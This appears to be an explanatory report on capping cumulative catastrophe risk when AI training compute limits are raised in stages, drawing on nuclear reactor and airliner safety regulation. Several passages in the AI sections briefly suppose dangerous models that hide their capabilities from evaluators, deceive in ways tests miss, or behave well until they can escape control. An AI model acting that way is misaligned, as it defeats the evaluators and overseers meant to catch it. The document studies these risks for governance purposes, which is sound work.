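# Per-step risk limits and total risk when AI training compute is raised in stages

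## How small risks add up over many compute steps

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations such as multiplications. For example, 10,000 chips each performing 400 trillion operations per second would complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. More training compute generally yields a more capable model, and developers have increased it quickly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) cites a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s.

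A compute cap is an upper limit on the training compute that a developer may use for a model. *Taking control* (2023), a report on extinction risks from advanced AI, urged governments to adopt such limits worldwide. Most such proposals also need a way to relax or end the cap, because a permanent one would give up any benefits that stronger models could bring. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one approach, in which the signatory states raise the limit in a series of gradual increases once an agreed condition holds.

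A compute step is one permitted increase in the cap on training compute, and a gate is the evaluation and approval decision required before that step. If every step doubles the cap, ten steps raise it about a thousandfold, say from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP, and the evaluators face ten gates. At each gate they must judge a model that does not exist yet, mostly from what they know about its predecessors.

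Evaluators in that position cannot promise zero risk. The per-step risk is the probability that a step will lead to catastrophe once its gate has approved it, and the per-step tolerance is the highest such risk the approval rule allows, for example 1%. (Gan takes "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Other definitions include catastrophic misuse by people.) Anyone who lives through the whole series will care more about the cumulative risk, which is the probability that at least one step leads to catastrophe. A risk budget is a limit on cumulative risk that is fixed in advance and divided among the steps.

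### What makes up the risk of one step

For a step to end in catastrophe, the new model has to be dangerous, the gate has to approve it anyway, and the approved model has to cause the catastrophe before anyone stops it. The per-step risk is then roughly a product:

P(dangerous) × P(approved, if dangerous) × P(catastrophe, if dangerous and approved)

With invented values of 10%, 5% and 20%, the product is 0.1%. The 5% is the gate's false acceptance rate.

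Splitting the risk into these factors is useful because different work lowers each one, and halving any one of them halves their product. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, lowers the chance that a model is dangerous. Better evaluations lower the false acceptance rate. Monitoring and the ability to shut a model down lower the chance that a dangerous model succeeds.

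*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, breaks the last factor down further. It considers developers who withdraw all their AI systems as soon as they see one clear and competent "catastrophe attempt", and restore them only after a fresh approval. Under that policy, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developers catch one. If a dangerous model is certain to make an attempt, and its first attempt either succeeds or is caught, a value of 20% for this factor means that the developers catch that attempt 80% of the time.

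Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. TD_Pilditch, in a forum post on forecasts of AI risk, warns that multiplying probabilities assumes a lot about how the uncertainties are related. The dangerous models that get past a gate may be the ones best at hiding what they can do. If these models cause a catastrophe 60% of the time, the product is 0.3% rather than 0.1%. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying the condition for a higher cap, whatever its intent, so a false acceptance rate that evaluators measured on cooperative test cases may be too low.

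The product is the risk before the gate's decision. The risk of an approved step is the product divided by the chance of approval. If the gate approves every safe model, the chance of approval is 90.5% and the risk of an approved step is 0.11%. If it rejects half of the safe models and still approves 5% of the dangerous ones, the risk rises to 0.22%, because dangerous models make up a larger share of the approvals. A gate that rejects more models therefore does not necessarily make an approved step safer.

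### From one step to many

Call the per-step risk p. One step passes without catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If p is the same at every step, and surviving the earlier steps does not change it, then two steps pass safely with probability (1 − p)^2 and N steps with probability (1 − p)^N. The cumulative risk is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of steps | 0.1% per step | 1% per step | 5% per step |
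|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |

If developers accept a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of 20 compute steps, they accept a total chance of about 18%.

To keep the cumulative risk at R over N steps, a regulator can limit the risk of each step to 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N). For a total of 1% over 20 steps, the limit is about 0.05% per step, or one in 2,000, which is also what dividing 1% by 20 gives. The hypothetical step with a risk of 0.1% has twice the allowed risk. Cutting its false acceptance rate from 5% to 2.5% would bring it within the limit. Equal limits are the simplest choice, but a regulator could allow less risk at early steps and more at later ones.

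### When the formula misleads

The derivation assumed that surviving the earlier steps does not change p, but it often does. Suppose that all developers rely on one alignment method, which has a 5% chance of not working at all. If it does not work, the first step ends in catastrophe, and if it works, no step does. The first step carries a risk of 5%, so the formula would give a total risk of 40% over ten steps. The correct total is still 5%, because whether the method works determines the outcome of all ten steps.

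In a milder and more realistic version, a failed method has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The first step then carries a risk of 5% × 20% = 1%, as in the middle column of the table, but ten steps carry a total risk of about 4.5% instead of 9.6%, and the total can never exceed 5%. The risk per step also falls, since each step without a catastrophe is some evidence that the method works. After ten such steps, the chance that the method has failed is down from 5% to about 0.6%, and the risk of the next step is about 0.1%.

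It is debatable how reassuring uneventful steps should be. A model with bad goals may be too weak to do harm, or may behave well until it has a real chance of success. In either case, a lack of incidents with small models is weak evidence about large ones. Gan expects danger to rise with capability because a more capable model is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), gives an illustrative scenario in which three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which developers at full speed cross in the last 3 of 18 months.

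When risk rises from step to step, the formula underestimates the total. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with each of eight steps, the last step has a risk of 12.8% and the total risk is about 23%. A regulator who measured the first step correctly and applied the formula would have expected a total of 0.8%.

A blind spot that recurs in every gate can do similar damage. Suppose evaluators have no test for one kind of deception. They wrongly approve 5% of the dangerous models they know how to recognise, but they approve every model that deceives in the unfamiliar way, at every gate. If the dangerous models are all of that kind, the per-step risk in the earlier example is 10% × 100% × 20% = 2%, and ten steps carry a risk of about 18%, where the evaluators believe it is 1%. A second team with the same tests would not help, although two independent error rates of 5% would multiply to 0.25%.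 The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the general problem that repeated signals may not be entirely independent, in which case repetition does not remove systematic error. It lists relevant variables that nobody is considering as one of the causes.

### An upper bound that does not need independence

A cruder calculation avoids the question of how the steps depend on one another. Add up the per-step risks, and the cumulative risk can be no larger than the sum:

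cumulative risk ≤ p1 + p2 + … + pN

The total risk over several steps is at most the sum of the risks of each step, a result called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Suppose a series of ten steps has 10,000 equally likely futures, and each step leads to catastrophe in 100 of them. The number of futures that contain a catastrophe is 1,000 if the ten groups of 100 never overlap, 100 if they overlap completely, and somewhere in between otherwise. Ten steps at 1% each therefore carry a total risk between 1% and 10%. If the steps are independent, the total is 9.6%, close to the top of that range.

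The total risk is at most the sum of the per-step risks, so a regulator who wants at most 1% over 20 steps can hold every step to 0.05% without knowing whether the risks share a cause. The limits can differ between steps, and evaluators may revise their estimates as evidence comes in, provided that each estimate is correct given what they know at the time. The sum can overstate the total risk by only a small amount when it is small, but it stops being useful as it gets large. For example, 50 steps at 5% add up to 250%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

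The condition that the estimates be correct is very hard to meet, because the bound applies to the true per-step risks, which evaluators do not know. In the blind-spot example, their estimates add up to 1% while the real total is 18%. They also have little data for correcting their estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that experts often rely on their best guesses about AI catastrophe because there is so little empirical evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that estimating a probability of 1% might take a thousand trials with at least ten bad outcomes. By that standard, estimating a per-step risk of 0.05% would take 20,000 trials, which is not an option for existential risks because even one bad outcome is too many.

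Current practice is not yet close to producing numbers of this kind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that third-party assessors estimate each company's risk, but notes that an existing assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative risk estimates.

### Risk per transition and risk per year

The risks discussed so far come from taking a step. Other risks depend on how long a condition lasts. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first kind "step risks", also known as transition risks, and the second kind "state risks". The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. A collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes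 a transition risk as a spike in risk during or just after a single risky event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

Delay affects the two kinds of risk differently. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which technological progress resembles Russian roulette, with each experiment carrying some chance of disaster. Changing when the experiments happen doesn't change the total risk, which falls only if some are skipped. If the danger comes from living with a given level of technology, the total risk grows with the time spent at that level, and moving sooner to a safer level reduces it. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat standing still as perfectly safe, since some risky technology may already exist.

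In Gan's model, a pause between two compute steps stops the danger that comes from advancing to stronger models, but the danger from models already in use continues each month. Continuing safety research during the pause reduces that second danger. Under the scenario's assumed research productivity, one year of research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been, though nobody has measured the real figure.

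Gan combines the two kinds of risk using hazards. A hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12% and gives a probability of about 11%, so here too the plain sum is slightly too high. The full-speed scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and Gan assumes that each kind of risk contributes half of the cumulative hazard, so either kind alone would give a 50% chance. Both the 75% and the even split are inputs to the scenario, not findings.

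A monthly risk limit caps total risk only if the number of months is also fixed, just as a per-step limit needs a fixed number of steps. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. With three companies, and with every company-month treated as independent, risk at that limit compounds to about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. In its worked example, the project aims for a total of around 40% and would set the monthly maximum above the 1% average because the early stages may be less risky.

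A compute cap also doesn't cleanly separate the risk that comes with each step from the risk that builds up over time. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models under an unchanged cap. Some of the risk of moving to stronger models would then arise between steps, without a review, and would build up over time.

The total risk under a stepped cap therefore has to include the risk from the years between steps as well as from the steps themselves. Ten steps at 0.1% each add up to 1%. If there is a two-year wait before each step, and catastrophe from other sources has a probability of 0.1% a year, the twenty years of waiting add another 2%. This waiting risk also affects how large each step should be.

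## Nuclear reactors: many small changes under one running total

The owner of a nuclear power plant changes it many times over the decades it runs. An owner may want to test some valves less often, for example, or keep a reactor running longer while mechanics repair a backup pump. Each change can add a little risk, and the regulator has to approve the important ones, much as a compute step has to pass a gate. The added risk lasts as long as the plant runs in its changed form. Regulators therefore measure it in accidents per year, which lets them keep a running total for each plant.

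In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides on such requests. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 (Revision 3), *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how NRC staff weigh the added risk.

### How engineers calculate the risk of a reactor

Core damage is severe overheating of a reactor's fuel, up to and including a meltdown. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year of operation. A CDF of 10^-4 a year means one accident, on average, in 10,000 reactor-years, such as 100 reactors each running for 100 years.

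Core damage may harm nobody outside the plant, because most reactors have a containment building that holds in radioactive material. The large early release frequency (LERF) covers only accidents in which a lot of this material escapes before people nearby can take shelter or leave. NRC staff use core damage frequency (CDF) as a stand-in for the risk of dying later from cancer, and LERF for the risk of dying soon after an accident. The underlying goal is for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces.

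Engineers calculate both frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of the ways a plant could fail. They begin with events that could start an accident, such as an earthquake or a loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. They use fault trees to calculate the probability of each system failure from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of one accident sequence, and adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the CDF. Engineers then model those sequences further to find which ones lead to a large early release.

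Suppose that a reactor's main cooling-water supply fails once every ten years, and that its emergency pump fails to start one time in 1,000. The reactor then loses both with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001 = 10^-4 a year. A second emergency pump of the same kind would lower this to 10^-7 a year if the pumps failed independently. But if the second pump fails one time in ten when the first does, perhaps because both use the same electricity supply, the frequency is 10^-5 a year, a hundred times higher.

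Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, described a similar case for the general public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). An assessor who finds this kind of sequence too likely may insist on a second emergency system, and then that one of the two run on electricity and the other on steam. HSE also warned that engineers have to fill gaps in the data with their own judgement, so nobody should take a calculated chance of one in a million literally. The figure means that the chance is roughly a hundredth of the chance of dying in a road accident in a given year.

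### Which changes NRC will consider

An owner who wants a change calculates how much it would raise CDF and LERF. The change has to pass on both.

| Increase in CDF per year | Increase in LERF per year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 | Below 10^-7 | "Very small": NRC considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | NRC considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total CDF is below 10^-4 and its total LERF below 10^-5 |
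| Above 10^-5 | Above 10^-6 | NRC would not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 4 × 10^-5 and its owner proposes a change that would add 3 × 10^-6. The new total would be 4.3 × 10^-5, so NRC can consider the request if the change also meets the LERF criteria. The same change would not qualify at a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10^-4. That plant's owner could still request a change that adds a very small amount of risk, but if there are signs that a plant's CDF is well above 10^-4, NRC staff want the owner to focus on lowering it.

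To be approved, a change that passes these tests must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), keep sufficient safety margins and preserve several layers of protection, and the owner must monitor its effects. NRC deliberately treats the boundaries between the regions as approximate, and its staff review a request more closely as the numbers approach a boundary. An owner can argue that a calculation overstates the risk, or that a change has benefits that the PRA leaves out.

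The thresholds are non-binding guidance. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper from a think tank that supports nuclear power, writes that such figures informed American decisions for decades without becoming formal requirements. When NRC staff proposed in 2023 to make the health goals a licensing requirement for new types of reactor, the commissioners rejected the idea.

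The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk, even though most plants are safer than the legal minimum. It could have let owners reduce safety to that minimum wherever the extra safety cost more than it was worth. It didn't because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. AI regulators would have at least as much reason to leave such a margin, since they have far less operating experience to draw on.

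### Adding up the changes

Suppose an owner asks for ten changes in succession, and each adds 9 × 10^-7 a year to the plant's CDF. Each change is "very small", so the owner never has to calculate the total CDF. Together the changes add 9 × 10^-6. A single request for that increase would have fallen into the middle row of the table, and NRC would have wanted evidence that the total CDF was below 10^-4. Twelve such changes add 1.08 × 10^-5, which NRC would not normally consider as a single request.

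The acceptance guidelines contain no numerical limit on the sum of past increases. To prevent owners from splitting a large change into small ones, NRC relies mainly on record-keeping. Ideally, the PRA behind each new request already includes the earlier changes, so that the owner calculates the effect of the tenth change on a plant that has already made the other nine. If some approved or pending changes are not yet in the PRA, the owner should report them with the new request, including:

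- the calculated effect of each change on CDF and LERF, and the equipment it affects;
- any arguments or extra precautions that the owner used to justify it;
- the results of monitoring since then.

When a request comes close to the thresholds, the owner should also discuss the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in the plant's risk. NRC reviewers can then object to a series of changes even if each one looks harmless alone. Control of the plant's total risk depends heavily on their willingness to object, because a very small change does not by itself trigger a calculation of the total.

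An up-to-date PRA also accounts for interactions between changes that simple addition misses. Suppose an accident sequence requires two independent pumps to fail and has a frequency of 5 × 10^-7 a year. One change doubles the first pump's failure probability, and another doubles the second's. Measured against the original plant, each change adds 5 × 10^-7, for a total of 10^-6. But together they make the sequence four times as frequent, an increase of 1.5 × 10^-6. If the owner updates the PRA after the first change, the second change is calculated to add 10^-6, and the two increases sum to the correct 1.5 × 10^-6.

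Owners may also combine several changes in one request, and NRC then compares their total effect with the thresholds. An owner can therefore offset a change that adds risk with one that reduces it. However, NRC does not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Risk estimates for rare events tend to be less certain, so the actual reduction might not offset the increase.

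Evaluators of compute steps could use the same main idea. At the tenth gate, for example, they would estimate the risk of the new step given everything developers had already built, and add it to an updated estimate for the rest of the series. Offsets would be harder to apply, because a reactor's owner can bring its total risk back down by installing better equipment, but a transition risk can't be reduced after it has been taken.

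### Why a low number is not enough

The NRC also requires defence in depth: successive layers of protection, so that one can compensate if another fails. The layers are a robust design that prevents trouble from starting, systems that prevent core damage if it does start, a containment that holds in radioactive material if the core is damaged, and measures such as evacuation if the material escapes.

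A calculation on its own can make a layer of protection look unnecessary. Suppose a PRA gives a CDF of 10^-6 a year and the containment would fail in one of every ten core damage accidents, so LERF is 10^-7. If the owner stopped maintaining the containment and it became useless, LERF would rise by 9 × 10^-7 to 10^-6, an increase small enough for NRC to consider if it looked only at the numbers. But suppose the engineers have overlooked a cause of core damage with a frequency of 10^-4 a year. Losing the containment would then raise the true LERF from about 10^-5 to about 10^-4, an increase about 100 times the one calculated from the PRA.

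NRC distinguishes three reasons why a PRA may be wrong. First, engineers may have the wrong failure rate for a pump. They can express this uncertainty as a probability distribution and compare its mean with the thresholds. Second, they may have chosen the wrong model of how people behave in an emergency. They can try alternative assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. Third, they may have left something out. This is harder to address, because it is difficult or impossible to estimate the size of a risk that nobody has analysed. NRC's example is the quality of a plant's organisation, because engineers cannot yet explicitly calculate how it affects risk.

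Reviewers judge defence in depth against seven considerations, including whether the layers remain in reasonable balance and whether the owner relies too heavily on procedures and staff to make up for weaker equipment. Accumulation is a problem here too, although these considerations are not numerical. During the revision of the guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked whether small effects on several considerations could amount to a significant loss of protection. NRC staff agreed in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* that they could, and changed the text to cover the collective effect.

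The NRC applies similar caution to the speed of a change. If an owner inspects a whole class of components less often, they may all deteriorate unnoticed and then fail together. When the evidence is uncertain and a change affects equipment across much of the plant, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change in phases. Monitoring should reveal any deterioration long before it could endanger the public.

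### The British limits on individual risk

British regulators start from the risk to an individual. In 1992, HSE judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. It set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) a year from any single large industrial plant. This was about the same as the average risk of dying in a road accident. HSE considered risks above that limit unacceptable. It considered risks below 1 in a million (10^-6) a year broadly acceptable and saw no reason to demand costly improvements to reduce them.

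HSE called a risk between the two limits "tolerable", meaning that people put up with it for the sake of a benefit and expect those in charge to keep reducing it. The law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so an operator whose risk is just under 10^-4 must still make any sensible improvement available. HSE added a stricter benchmark of 10^-5 for new nuclear power stations.

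The British limit of 10^-4 and the American CDF threshold of 10^-4 apply to different quantities. A core damage accident may release little radioactive material, and the wind may carry a release away from a particular house. HSE estimated that most people living near a plant that met its standards would face a risk of about 1 in a million a year from accidents and normal operation together.

Someone who lived for 80 years at the British limit would have a 0.8% chance of dying because of the plant, and three such plants nearby would roughly triple that.

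The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, kept both limits in its July 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. A government taskforce had called for a review of the guidance on tolerable risk, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), and ONR expects to publish the final principles in December 2026. In the draft, ONR also tells its inspectors not to accept averaging risk over time, such as a dangerous month over a safe year, as an operator's only justification for raised risk. It also tells them to be wary when an operator keeps extending a period of raised risk that was supposed to be short.

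### What 10^-4 means for the world's reactors

A limit that seems strict for one reactor can allow accidents across a large fleet. If 400 reactors each have a CDF of exactly 10^-4 and run for 50 years, they complete 20,000 reactor-years, and the expected number of core damage accidents is

400 × 50 × 10^-4 = 2

If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86%. To lower that chance to 10%, each reactor would need a CDF of about 5 × 10^-6, nearly twenty times lower.

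By coincidence, the world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation since the 1950s. In that time, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is 1.5 × 10^-4 accidents, or 2.5 × 10^-4 damaged cores, per reactor-year. Counting partial melting in early and experimental reactors would raise both figures.

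Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate. A standard 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 × 10^-4 to 4 × 10^-4 a year. The probability of three or more accidents would have been about 32% if the true average had been 10^-4, but only about 0.1% if it had been 10^-5. The record is therefore consistent with 10^-4, and the average rate across the past fleet was almost certainly higher than 10^-5, although some designs may have been much safer than others.

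British predictions were lower, but they were for large releases of radioactive material from modern British designs. In 1988, HSE put the chance at about 1 in a million a year, or between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 after allowing for factors it could not calculate. By 1992, it considered the chance significantly lower than 1 in 100,000. Worldwide, there have been two accidents with large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This rate does not refute HSE's estimates, because the world's reactors include older and weaker designs. HSE argued, for instance, that it would be extremely difficult to disable a British plant's protective systems as the Chernobyl staff had done.

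Experience could hardly confirm the figure either. Britain had about 35 power reactors in 1992, and at 10^-5 a year each, they would have produced one large release about every 2,900 years. The increments in NRC's table are smaller still. If all 400 reactors in the example made a change that added 10^-6 a year, the result would be one extra accident every 2,500 years. Nobody can check estimates this small by counting accidents. Aviation regulators face the same problem with their limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. Regulators have to check the parts of the calculation instead, such as how often pumps fail.

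The accidents show where such calculations are weakest. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor and switched off its emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the staff disabled one safety device after another to run a test. Both groups disabled several layers of protection at once, which undermines a calculation that multiplies the failure probabilities of separate layers. HSE acknowledged that engineers had too little data to predict how often people would misunderstand a plant in this way. It judged that such human factors would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. That is a wide margin for error compared with the increments NRC assesses.

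### One limit for each reactor, each site or the whole fleet

At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami disabled several reactors on the same site. Most PRAs, before and since, have covered one reactor at a time. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) report an NRC study of an American site with two nearly identical reactors, as it stood in 2012. Each reactor had a CDF of 1.25 × 10^-4 a year, slightly above the total in NRC's guidelines. The frequency of accidents that would damage both cores was 1.3 × 10^-5 a year.

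The chance of at least one core damage accident at the site is therefore about 2.4 × 10^-4 a year (twice the figure for one reactor, minus the overlap). A limit on each reactor leaves out nearly half of that risk and does not show how often both reactors fail together. If their accidents were independent, the probability of both in the same year would be about 1.6 × 10^-8. The study's estimate is about 800 times higher. Earthquakes account for 53% of the double accidents, and loss of the plant's cooling-water service accounts for another 25%. The exact figures are uncertain because Cooper and Kuritzky assumed that an earthquake would often break matching equipment in both reactors, and their simplified method can overestimate the overlap.

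Britain's draft principles include one measure for a whole site. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, ONR treats a total frequency above 10^-5 a year at a site as unacceptable, and its inspectors would not press for improvements below 10^-7. But this measure does not limit the number of sites, so ten sites at 10^-5 would together have a frequency of 10^-4 a year.

In 1988, HSE suggested a limit for an entire national programme: one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from any of a future group of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. This allows each reactor a risk of 5 × 10^-6 a year if there are 20 reactors, or 2 × 10^-6 if there are 50. The argument for such a limit is that an accident at any plant can harm the whole country, so the public bears the combined risk. By the same reasoning, a national total is incomplete because, as HSE noted, an accident at some French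 reactors could affect southern Britain.

In 1992, HSE replaced the programme limit with a limit on major accidents at each plant. It still believed that there must be some maximum tolerable number of reactors, but saw no way to calculate it. Nobody knew how safe future designs would be, and competing companies would propose new stations one at a time. Under a fixed total, permission for a new station would depend on how much of the allowed risk earlier stations had used. HSE preferred to leave the combined risk to a broad judgement that also considered the benefits of nuclear power and the alternatives to it.

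This leaves a gap for small changes as well as for new plants. If each of 400 reactors made the ten "very small" changes described earlier, no single request would look alarming, but the reactors' combined CDF would rise by 3.6 × 10^-3 a year. Over 50 years, that is 0.18 expected extra accidents, or about a 16% chance of at least one.

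## Airliners: one accident target divided among failures and flight hours

In the 1960s, British aviation regulators writing safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, started from the overall rate of serious accidents. They estimated how much of that rate came from faulty aircraft systems, and later divided that share among the failures that could bring an aircraft down. This gave a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour) for each such failure, which American and European regulators still use.

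### How regulators arrived at 10^-9

A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on an aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all engine power. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, recounts the history of the limit in an appendix to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a former association of European regulators, gave a similar account in JAA's *System Design and Analysis*. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of those accidents. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

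10^-6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The accident rate came from historical evidence, though only to the nearest power of ten. The 10% also refers to past accidents, but the FAA describes it as a rough estimate. The number of failure conditions and the equal division among them were conventions, and the JAA said it had assumed the number "arbitrarily". Regulators also had to decide that new aircraft could be as dangerous as existing ones but no worse, which the JAA justified only by saying that it seemed reasonable.

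Regulators divided the total because it was hard to enforce. To show that a design met the limit of 10^-7 for all its systems together, engineers would have had to analyse every system numerically and add up the results, which British regulators found impractical while certifying Concorde. With a fixed limit for each failure condition, engineers can assess the conditions one at a time, but nobody is required to add up the risks as in a reactor's risk assessment.

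The sum can therefore exceed the original target. A design with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total of 3 × 10^-7. The FAA also accepts that a calculated probability up to three times the limit may still be "on the order of" 10^-9. If all 300 conditions were at three times the limit, the total would be 9 × 10^-7, nearly the all-cause accident rate that the derivation started from. Real designs may have a much lower total, since many failure conditions can be far below the limit.

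The expected number of accidents also depends on the number of aircraft. The FAA wants each catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours. A single failure condition at 10^-9 per hour would then occur 0.09 times on average, which fits the FAA's description. But 100 such conditions would cause an average of nine accidents.

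The FAA now says its probabilities are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept the values from the Concorde programme because aircraft designed to these values and the other safe-design rules have had an acceptable safety record. The case for 10^-9 therefore rests more on decades of flying than on the original division by 100.

### Why the calculation is not enough

Less severe failures have looser limits, so the classification of a failure decides how much evidence a manufacturer must provide.

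| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10^-3 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | about 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 |

A second rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, however low its calculated probability. If a part could destroy the aircraft by breaking, a manufacturer generally can't get it approved by arguing that it almost never breaks. JAA warned that even extensive service without such a failure "can never be enough". The design needs a backup, and the calculation is then of the chance that both the part and its backup fail.

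A backup may have failed already without anyone noticing. The FAA gives an example in which a hidden failure is present with probability 4 × 10^-3 and a second failure occurs with probability 2.5 × 10^-7. Their product is 10^-9, but the design does not pass, because the FAA limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. With this design, one flight in 250 would take off with the hidden failure already present, and the second failure alone would then cause a disaster.

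Software does not fit the calculation well. The JAA considered it infeasible to estimate the number or kind of errors left in a program after testing. Regulators instead ask for more rigorous development where an error would have worse effects. AI models pose a similar problem because their evaluators have no table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

### Longer flights on two engines

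An aircraft that loses one of its two engines can normally use the other to reach an airport. The farther away the airport is, the longer the remaining engine has to keep working. In 1953, American regulators restricted airliners with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport with one engine out. They exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

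Engines became more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit on diversion time in stages. The agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000, it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when airports within 180 minutes were unavailable. Its 2007 rule allowed approvals for still longer diversions, including 240 minutes in certain regions.

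FAA made the longer diversions conditional on the rate of in-flight shutdowns, which it measures per 1,000 hours of engine operation. A simple formula shows how the two are related. Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and T the length of the diversion in hours. Either of the two engines may fail first, so the first failure has a frequency of 2λ per flight hour. The chance that the other engine fails during the diversion is about λT. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines is about

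2λ × λT = 2λ²T per flight hour

To keep this chance constant as the diversion time T grows, the engine failure rate λ must fall in proportion to 1/√T. For example, a diversion four times as long requires engines that fail half as often.

The table applies the formula to the limits in the current regulation, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, which adopted the 120-minute and 180-minute figures from earlier guidance. The 207-minute approval uses the 180-minute standard.

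| Longest diversion | First allowed | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, at most | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 10 × 10^-9 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10^-9 |
| 207 minutes (North Pacific) | 2000 | 0.02 | 2.8 × 10^-9 |
| 240 minutes (certain regions) | 2007 | 0.01 | 0.8 × 10^-9 |

At 120 minutes, for example, λ is 5 × 10^-5 and T is 2, so 2λ²T is 10^-8. Keeping that chance the same at 180 minutes would have required a shutdown rate of about 0.041 per 1,000 engine hours (0.05 × √(120/180)). The FAA required 0.02, so the calculated chance fell by about three quarters even though the diversions became longer.

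That comparison makes the 180-minute stage look stricter than it was. If an aircraft qualifies for 120 minutes with a shutdown rate above 0.02, its manufacturer must list corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Once airlines have made those corrections, the chance at 120 minutes is 1.6 × 10^-9. Moving to 180 minutes at the same shutdown rate raises that chance by half. Keeping the chance constant would have required a rate of about 0.016.

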